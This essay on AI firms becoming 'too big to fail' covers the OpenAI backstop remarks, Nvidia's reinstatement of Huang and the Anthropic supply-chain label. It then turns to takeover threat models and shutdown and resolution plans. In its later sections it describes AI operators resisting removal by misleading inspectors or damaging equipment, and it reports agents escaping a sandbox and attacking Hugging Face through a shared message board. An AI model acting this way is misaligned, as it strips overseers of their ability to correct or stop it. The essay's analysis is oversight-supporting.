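On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He put its spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year.

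Like the large banks, OpenAI would have gained from a guarantee even if it never defaulted. If lenders saw a 5 percent chance of default each year and expected a default to lose them 60 percent of their money, a full guarantee would save a company about $300 million a year in interest on $10 billion of debt.

OpenAI had asked for other help in October 2025, when it urged the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and their equipment. On a $10 billion project that fully qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion. This would be a subsidy rather than a bailout, because the company would get the money whether or not it was in financial trouble.

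David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Friar's remark by saying there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. His promise is more believable than most promises never to rescue a firm because he argued that these firms are replaceable.

Some Democrats wanted more than a promise. In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI about its spending and the risk that taxpayers would have to rescue it, and that November Senator Adam Schiff published an article against bailing out AI companies. Congress may still approve a bailout in a crisis. The House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue fund on 29 September 2008, then passed it four days later, after share prices plunged.

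### Whether an AI company could fail like a bank

AI companies have no depositors who can demand their money back overnight. A business that loses access to one model can usually switch to another, though it may have to rewrite and retest some software. If an AI company failed, its chips, buildings and models would still exist, and a bankruptcy court could sell them. Similarly, when WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, after the telecoms boom of the 1990s, their shareholders lost everything but their cables kept carrying traffic.

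The case for treating AI companies like banks depends on how they and their suppliers pay for data centres. Madhani and Rugaber report in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026) that the biggest technology firms have spent roughly $800 billion on data centres this year. They also cite an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that AI investment could total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, about 3.6 percent of the US economy over the period. Much of the money is borrowed. In 2025, Meta arranged about $27 billion for a single data centre in Louisiana through a separate company, mostly by selling bonds to investment funds.

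Suppose five data centres cost 10 each, and each is financed with 2 of equity and 8 of debt. If one owner fails and its centre sells for 8, the lenders lose nothing. If demand for AI disappoints and all five are for sale at once, each might sell for only 5, and the lenders would lose 15 in total. Pension funds and insurers could be among them. The British state could wait for better prices for Northern Rock's mortgages, but these lenders cannot, because chips lose value within a few years.

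Sacks's argument therefore applies to the failure of one company but not to a collapse in demand that hits all five. Farhi and Tirole's model predicts that governments help in that situation. Officials could still let the AI companies' shareholders lose everything, since the data centres could run under new owners. They could limit their help to cutting interest rates or supporting the lenders. Falling share prices could create pressure to help before anyone defaults. AI shares have added to household wealth and spending, and Madhani and Rugaber reported that some economists feared a continued fall in the market could slow growth.

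### Government stakes in AI companies

Another idea is for the public to own part of the AI companies before any crisis. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest partly in AI companies and give every citizen a share of the returns. It also reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in itself, worth about $43 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. That is more than the combined value of the 49 corporate investments the Trump administration had announced since January 2025, which Osmonbekov (2026) puts at $30.8 billion in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*.

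A stake of this kind would give taxpayers some of the profit if AI succeeds, which a guarantee alone would not. But 5 percent is too little to control a company, and like the Pentagon's stakes in its suppliers, it could make officials more reluctant to act against OpenAI. It would also give the government a new reason to rescue the company, though a weak one if the rescue cost much more than the stake was worth.

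The government has a financial interest in Nvidia's sales to China. In 2025 it allowed some chip exports there in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and that December it let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip there in return for 25 percent. The government therefore gives up revenue if its officials decide that these chips are too dangerous to export.

### How Nvidia's chief executive got his job back

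The US government has restricted Nvidia's sales to China while relying on the company for AI chips. In April 2025, it began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and purchase commitments. That August, the government agreed to grant licenses in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China.

Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether Megaspeed passed restricted chips to China. Huang says that, as far as he knows, it did not. The senators also cited reports that an earlier Commerce Department inquiry changed course after Nvidia contacted officials there. If those reports are right, Nvidia received favourable treatment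 well before anyone questioned Huang's position.

Nvidia lost about $800 billion in market value that week, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation, did not intend to take him back and had hired a search firm to find a successor. Nvidia reported strong earnings the same day, but AI shares kept falling.

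President Trump had already begun to argue publicly for Huang's return. On Sunday 22 November he pressed the case by telephone at a board meeting, according to *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026), which takes its title from a phrase Huang's allies used about him. Vice President JD Vance also lobbied the directors, who voted unanimously on Monday morning to reinstate Huang.

In its announcement, Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead. It also said "input from senior levels" of the government had made it confident he was not a security risk. The board kept its own investigation open, set up a committee on national security and export controls, and began looking for the company's first chief compliance officer.

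Besides giving Nvidia's directors an opinion about security, officials told them that Huang was not facing criminal charges, according to ABC News' *Trump administration assured Nvidia Huang wasn't facing criminal charges, sources say* (2026). According to Osmonbekov, Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he had assured the board his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities law if it rehired Huang.

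If Trump's account is accurate, this is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that officials gave a company leniency in return for keeping a particular manager. Prosecutors at least collected fines from HSBC and Boeing. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026), thinks the directors could have been liable for poor oversight if they had kept Huang in early November, and that the government's assurances removed much of that risk.

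Trump's promise may not hold, however. He publicly urged Nvidia to continue investigating its own compliance with export controls (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The Securities and Exchange Commission and the FBI had open investigations when Huang returned. California's attorney general and Congress were also investigating, and the president cannot call them off.

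Members of both parties attacked the decision. Warren called it reckless, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). House committees questioned Huang for about 12 hours on 1 December. In its summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority complained that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, although in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

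### What the rise in Nvidia's shares measured

Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent on the day Huang returned, their biggest daily gain since 2003 (The Straits Times, *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). The company's value went from roughly $3 trillion to $4 trillion. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, treats the increase as the value investors placed on Huang.

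That is probably too high, because investors learned at the same time that Huang was back, the leadership fight had ended, and the president firmly supported Nvidia. Suppose investors had seen a 30 percent chance of penalties or export limits that would cut Nvidia's value by $600 billion. Removing that risk would add $180 billion, whoever ran the company. Nvidia's shares had also fallen during a wider sell-off driven by worries about the borrowing behind AI, and they might have partly recovered anyway.

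Trump gave a reason that closely matches Hart and Moore's theory. He told CNBC that Huang's case differed from other corporate scandals because of "the vast amount of knowledge in his brain", and he feared that a Chinese firm would hire Huang. Huang owns only about 3.5 percent of Nvidia, too little to outvote the other shareholders, so his bargaining power came from his skill and reputation. It is doubtful that he could have taken such a job, though, because American rules already restrict US citizens from helping China make advanced chips.

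Eleven days was too short to show how badly Nvidia would do without Huang, because the company plans its products years ahead. Its engineers also stayed, and the Taiwanese company TSMC kept making its chips. Nvidia's strong November earnings covered a period when Huang was still in charge, so they are not evidence of how his successor performed.

The way Huang ran Nvidia may also have made him harder to replace. According to Rogelberg, Nvidia had no clear succession plan, and as many as 60 people reported directly to Huang. With that many direct reports, few other executives can learn to run the whole business. If a government protects executives because they are hard to replace, other executives have a reason not to train successors. Officials could reduce that incentive by requiring essential suppliers to keep a tested succession plan, much as bank regulators require resolution plans.

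Trump had other reasons to help Huang. Huang advised the White House on AI and had donated a large sum towards Trump's new ballroom. Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025, according to Madhani and Rugaber, though the White House says outside institutions manage them without his involvement. Curi and colleagues say Trump and Vance also valued Huang because he championed open models, which anyone can download and run, over the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

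### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and the company's Claude models became the first advanced AI models on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow every lawful use of Claude. He set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

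Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the label. Officials had previously aimed such measures at companies linked to foreign adversaries. Hegseth at first said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but the formal notice in March covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. The difference mattered to Anthropic's owners because the broader version could have cut the company off from the cloud providers it runs on.

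The government argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during an operation the company disapproved of. Officials said that the law already forbade unlawful surveillance, and that choosing military suppliers was their job, not the courts'.

Anthropic replied that it could not switch off or change a model already running on the military's own systems. It said that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government buys. It argued that the Pentagon could end the contract and buy from someone else if it disliked the terms, but that the label went further and punished the company for stating its views in public.

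Both sides' positions on the contract are reasonable. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier whose conditions it cannot accept, and a company may decline to sell for purposes it considers dangerous. The label is harder to defend, because ending the contract would have addressed most of the Pentagon's stated concern. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, made a similar point when she temporarily blocked the measures in March 2026.

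Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because the Pentagon had invoked two laws and only the federal appeals court in Washington reviews decisions under one of them. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It reasoned that financial harm to one company weighed less than interference with the military's choice of AI during a war. In August a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the label. The steel companies got a clearer result in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled on the whole dispute within two months.

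Government agencies never stopped using Claude completely. The military reportedly used it in the strikes on Iran that began the day after Trump's order. In a March memo, the Pentagon gave units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products but allowed exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative, much like the waivers for banned contractors. In April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, even though the government had called the company a danger to its supply chain.

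The punishment did limited damage to Anthropic's owners. The whole $200 million contract was worth less than 2 percent of the $14 billion a year the company was earning by February 2026. Anthropic told the court that the label could cost it far more, possibly billions of dollars, by frightening away other customers. But its sales kept growing fast, and in November 2026 it had what The Straits Times calls a "super-sized market debut". With so many private customers, Anthropic could refuse terms that a company like Lockheed Martin would find hard to turn down.

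### How much the two cases can prove

The theory seems at first to fit both cases. The government protected a manager it thought nobody could replace, and it punished Anthropic, whose rivals could do the same work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

| | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' concern | Possible smuggling and a security risk | Limits on military use |
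| Government's response | Pressed the board to reinstate the chief executive | Labelled the company a risk and told agencies to stop using its models |
| Substitutes | Other chip designers, too small to meet demand quickly | Several comparable models, though some units sought exemptions |
| Relations with the White House | Adviser and donor | Public critic of some of its AI policies |
| Managers | Huang returned after 11 days | Amodei stayed |
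| Owners | Gained about $1 trillion in a day | Lost some government sales |

But political favouritism would produce the same results. Huang was an ally of the president. Amodei had publicly opposed chip sales to China, and Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring people to win favourable regulation. If dependence and favouritism were equally likely to produce these outcomes, the two cases give no reason to prefer either explanation.

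The cases also differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. One concerned an executive whom his board had let go, and the other a contract. Nvidia's troubles had shaken the whole stock market, whereas Anthropic was still privately owned in February. The same president made both decisions, so we can infer little from them about how another administration would behave.

A better test would be a critic the government could not replace, or a friend it easily could. SpaceX came close to being such a critic during its 2025 quarrel with the government, and it kept its contracts, which supports dependence as the explanation. Intel's case is less clear. In August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged conflicts of interest involving China, then changed his mind after meeting him. Within weeks the government had agreed to take its 10 percent stake in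 the company. Tan had been in the job for only five months, so he can hardly have been irreplaceable, and the meeting and the deal probably did more to save him.

The investigations of Nvidia may provide more evidence. If the Justice Department fines the company over smuggled chips and Huang keeps his job, the government will have protected the manager while making shareholders pay. If officials drop the case without explanation, the promise Trump described will look much more important.

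## Whether AI-run production would be protected in the same way

Trump wanted Nvidia to keep Huang because of what Huang knew. Several writers on AI risk think AI systems could one day have a stronger hold on governments than any executive, because nobody else would know how to run the factories and utilities that people depend on. In such AI-run production, AI systems would make most operating decisions. The banks, steelworks and chipmakers that governments have rescued or seized all had people who could run them, so they are only indirect evidence about plants that no person could run.

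### How AI could become too costly to stop

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told an influential version of the story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software that at first helps managers run companies goes on to replace most of the managers, and companies without it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals threaten human survival, people rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

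In one variant, governments demand detailed reports from these companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax theirs too. When citizens ask officials to shut the companies down, officials find that this would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Critch thinks competition could produce this result whichever jobs AI took over first, so fixing or closing a single company would not prevent it.

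Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, described a more sudden failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He fears that training will produce some AI systems that seek influence and make themselves useful as long as people can still manage without them. In this scenario, society would eventually be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems would then have no reason to keep cooperating. Reducing dependence in advance might be very expensive, and a country that slowed down alone would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he added that people who had delegated enough work to AI would have no other options, and that the AI systems could stop them from taking the work back.

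*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might lose the skills to run things themselves. Firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even if AI cannot do the work yet. The paper also explains why the state might go along with this. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work less, as some oil-rich states do, and so has less reason to listen to their complaints.

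The argument therefore has four steps: AI comes to run essential production, people lose the skill to run it themselves, stopping the AI becomes too costly, and the state tolerates the harm the AI does. The first step has barely begun. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Wee, 2026) reports that about half of England's public hospital trusts have AI tools for reviewing chest X-rays and 86 percent of British financial firms surveyed use AI. But the X-ray tools assist radiologists who can still read the images themselves.

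A mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives the second step some theoretical support. In the model, people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have. Suppose that each month they regain an amount equal to a tenth of their remaining skill. A workforce with 50 percent of its old skill would gain 5 percentage points in the first month, while one with 1 percent would gain only a tenth of a point. In the model, a society that had handed a task over completely and then lost the AI could not recover the skill through policy alone. Doing a fifth of the work without AI would prevent much of the loss.

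The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its rates of skill loss but not its point of no return. Its assumption about relearning is also doubtful, because apprentices start with no skill and still learn if someone can teach them. Retired staff or foreign engineers could teach for a while.

### What replacing an AI system would cost

The third step can happen even if the state keeps all its legal powers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can have the authority and physical access it needs to stop a system and still hesitate because it has no workable alternative.

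Suppose an AI system runs a plant whose output is worth 100 a month, and replacing it would cut output to 40 for six months while engineers install and test another system. The country would lose 360 of output. A government that weighs only this loss against the harm the system causes will tolerate any harm smaller than 360. If the system causes 10 of harm a month through accidents, the harm avoided by replacing it takes three years to match the lost output. An official who looks one year ahead compares 120 of harm with 360 of lost output and leaves the system in place.

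Waiting can make the next decision harder. If the cost of replacement rises by 20 a month as experienced staff retire, it reaches 600 after a year. The official compares this with 120 of harm and waits again. Each decision looks sensible, but together they let the harm continue indefinitely.

### Three situations

The loss depends on who else can do the work. The table compares three situations, using invented figures for plants that each normally produce 100 units a month.

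| Situation | What happens during replacement | Cost of replacement | Whom or what the state might protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human owner uses AI that a rival model could replace | Output falls to 80 for one month | 20 | Probably nobody |
| One model runs 20 plants, and all must switch at once | Output falls to 40 for six months at each plant | 7,200 | The model, and perhaps its developer |
| Only one AI operator can run the plant, and it resists removal | Output falls to 40 for two years, with a 30 percent chance of losing equipment worth 1,000 | 1,740 | The AI operator |

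The owner in the first row would be easier to discipline than most owners have been, because the AI does the skilled work. Hart and Moore's managers are protected by their own skill, and this owner would lack that protection. The state could give the plant to a new owner and leave the AI running, or keep the owner and change the AI. It also would not need the goodwill of a large workforce, which it did need at Scunthorpe. Automation could therefore make human owners more vulnerable before it makes AI systems hard to remove.

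When one model runs many firms, a government can easily replace it at one plant but not at all of them at once, because engineers and computing capacity would run short, as buyers for failed banks do in a general crisis. The government could instead switch 20 plants at a rate of one a month, losing 20 units per plant, or 400 in all. If each plant did 10 units of harm a month until it was switched, the delay would add 1,900. The total of 2,300 is far below the 7,200 lost by switching every plant at once, so an immediate switch would make sense only if each plant did more than about 36 units of harm a month. A government would probably tolerate a moderate flaw for many months while it phased the model out.

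A state might fail to notice a flaw in a widely used AI model. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that an unusual case can make every copy of a model fail in the same way, and that someone checking the results could mistake the matching errors for agreement. Firms may still prefer the most popular model because they expect more help if they all fail together. In Farhi and Tirole's economic model, banks take the same risks for a similar reason.

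The state could protect the model without protecting its developer's shareholders. If the developer went bankrupt or broke the law, new owners could run the same model on the same computers with the same staff. The state's dependence on the model therefore supports the claim that a government might tolerate a harmful AI system, but not that it would have to tolerate the system's owners.

All four steps apply in the third situation. An AI operator that resisted removal could withhold its work, mislead inspectors or damage equipment, and the state would have to bargain with it or accept the loss. But comparing 1,740 with the harm so far would be a mistake, because such an operator may do much more harm later. Christiano's argument implies that the state should act while it can still replace the operator, even if the damage so far is small.

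AI systems have already evaded controls, though not to keep control of a plant. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their isolated environment, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the agents communicated through a message board they had set up. Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew where the agents came from. The incident makes resistance by AI systems more plausible, but Hugging Face could stop these agents without losing anything it needed.

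### Reasons for doubt, and replies

Unlike Huang's knowledge, software is easy to copy. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, the best openly available models are about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running a copy takes only a few. A government with a copy could therefore keep a plant going without the developer.

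In practice, a state that wanted to replace an owner would need more than the model. Wee lists data, encryption keys, licences, staff and replacement computing capacity, and notes that moving a customer's data may not reproduce what a proprietary model did with it. Easy copying helps a state remove an owner, but it also makes a harmful model harder to get rid of. Barnett argues that no one can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

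Competition among models also makes each one less essential, though moving work to a new supplier can take much longer than finding one. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours but gave its units 180 days to switch.

Two suppliers may also depend on the same infrastructure. Woods (2025) points to failures at Amazon's cloud service, Microsoft's Azure and the internet company Cloudflare in late 2025, each of which cut off services for many unrelated users. A hospital with two AI suppliers is no safer in such an outage than a hospital with one if both suppliers run on the cloud that fails.

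Governments can seize the chips and buildings that AI runs on. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, so officials know where to go. But past seizures mostly aimed to keep plants running, and cutting the power to a data centre does the opposite. It may not stop the harmful activity either. Perez identifies six places where officials could interrupt an AI agent:

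- the model that produces its instructions;
- its connections to tools and other services;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
- the servers that run the model;
- the chips in those servers;
- the power supply.

Different firms often control an AI agent's program, the model it uses and the servers they run on, so an agent stopped in one place may carry on elsewhere. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available, and someone can restart the program on another machine. Shutting down the model's servers cuts off all its other users but does not cancel orders the agent has already sent. If some of the servers are abroad, the state faces the problem the Dutch government had with Nexperia.

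Voters may demand action, as they did against bankers. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that AI's poor polling already threatens the industry's government support. He thinks the "too big to fail" story helps the industry resist this pressure, since politicians do not want to preside over a stock market crash. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state funded by AI profits can ignore voters. That is possible in the long run, but elected governments still have to win elections. Voters might also oppose a shutdown if it cut off their electricity, which seems a more immediate obstacle to government action.

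The slower scenarios also assume that AI will progress without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account. A long shortage of chips or money could leave firms using AI tools alongside people for decades, which would give governments time to preserve human skills.

### Pausing research and stopping a service

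In August 2026 OpenAI feared that Astra, a model it was developing, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but went on developing it. The pause restricted OpenAI's own research and did not take away a service customers already relied on, so it is weak evidence that anyone would stop a model that was running hospitals. Barnett recommends restricting the training of dangerous new models partly because people could go on using existing ones.

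A US government order interrupted an AI service in June 2026. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method. Anthropic objected to the order. Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had changed a release at the government's request, also thought officials had overreacted.

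The government could clearly act quickly against a leading AI company. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier, so most customers had managed without it the previous week. A model that had run payment systems for five years would be a much harder test of whether the government would act.

Harmful AI can keep running for reasons other than dependence. Perez had two language models classify records of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, they usually lacked legal authority in cases of economic and informational harm, and technical means in cases of physical harm or harm from AI agents. The study did not measure how much anyone needed the systems, so it cannot show how often dependence mattered. It suggests that better laws and controls could prevent some harm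 before essential services depend on AI.

### Resolution plans for AI services

A procedure like bank resolution could work for an AI company that went bankrupt or broke the law. Officials would take over the model, its computers and its contracts, then find a new owner. If the model itself was harmful, their job would be harder, because they would have to keep its customers supplied without it.

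The closest precedent for the first problem is the failure of UKCloud, a British company that provided computing services to public bodies. A court ordered its liquidation in October 2022. The government supplied £20 million of working capital and covered some of the liquidator's costs. By February 2023 the customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption, and the company's services had closed. The state therefore preserved the critical function but let the firm close. However, work that depends on one company's AI model would probably be harder to move than stored data and ordinary software.

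Wee calls the money missing in such a failure a "continuity-funding gap". The owners could cover it in advance. If a service costs 5 a month to run and its customers need six months to leave, the company could set aside 30 that its lenders cannot claim. Shareholders would then pay for the transition, as they do when a bank has enough capital to absorb its own losses.

Services that rely on AI need tested fallbacks in case a model proves harmful. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to sort patients by urgency, approve payments or keep water flowing. He would also require manual stop controls on equipment, offline copies of essential records and a delay before certain irreversible actions take effect.

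In the earlier example, a fallback that held output at 80 during a two-month replacement would reduce the cost from 360 to 40. The official who tolerated 120 of harm a year would now replace the system. If the fallback cost 2 a month to maintain, the country would pay 24 a year for the ability to prevent that harm. But the plant's owner might see only the expense, and a competitor without a fallback could charge less. A rule requiring every competitor to maintain a fallback would remove that advantage.

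Having several suppliers reduces the cost further. West Hawaii Today's *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), an early opinion article on the subject, recommended against relying too heavily on any one model. European law already requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and financial firms to have tested exit plans for important technology services. But a second contract is of little use if the second supplier has no spare capacity or nobody has tried its model on the actual work.

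Public access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would let other companies run the model if its developer failed. Releasing the weights would also be almost impossible to reverse, and Barnett warns that governments might be unable to stop people from using a dangerous model afterward. It would be safer for a public body to hold a secure copy and regularly check that another operator could run it. That would protect customers against the developer's failure, but not against a flaw in the model.

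Few laws require shutdown plans. Of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything, and only three of those apply to AI systems already in use. None requires action at several of the six places at once. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not passed, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident. It would also have the secretary consider requiring developers to prepare to switch to a backup. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published in November, asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures that such proposals rely on.

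Banks' experience suggests that written plans can't be relied on. Zhang (2026) observes that nobody seemed to bother with banks' resolution plans or the special liquidation procedure during the panic of March 2023. Governments also relax the rules requiring such plans when the danger seems remote. Roland (2026), in *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*, reported that the FDIC proposed in June 2026 to raise the threshold for requiring plans from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion.

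People can rehearse AI fallbacks under real conditions, whereas a bank cannot stage a run on itself to test its plan. A hospital can turn off its AI for one shift a month, for example, and a utility can run a single district by hand. Regular rehearsals would preserve some of the staff's skill and let officials estimate the cost of replacing the AI without relying on the company that sells it.
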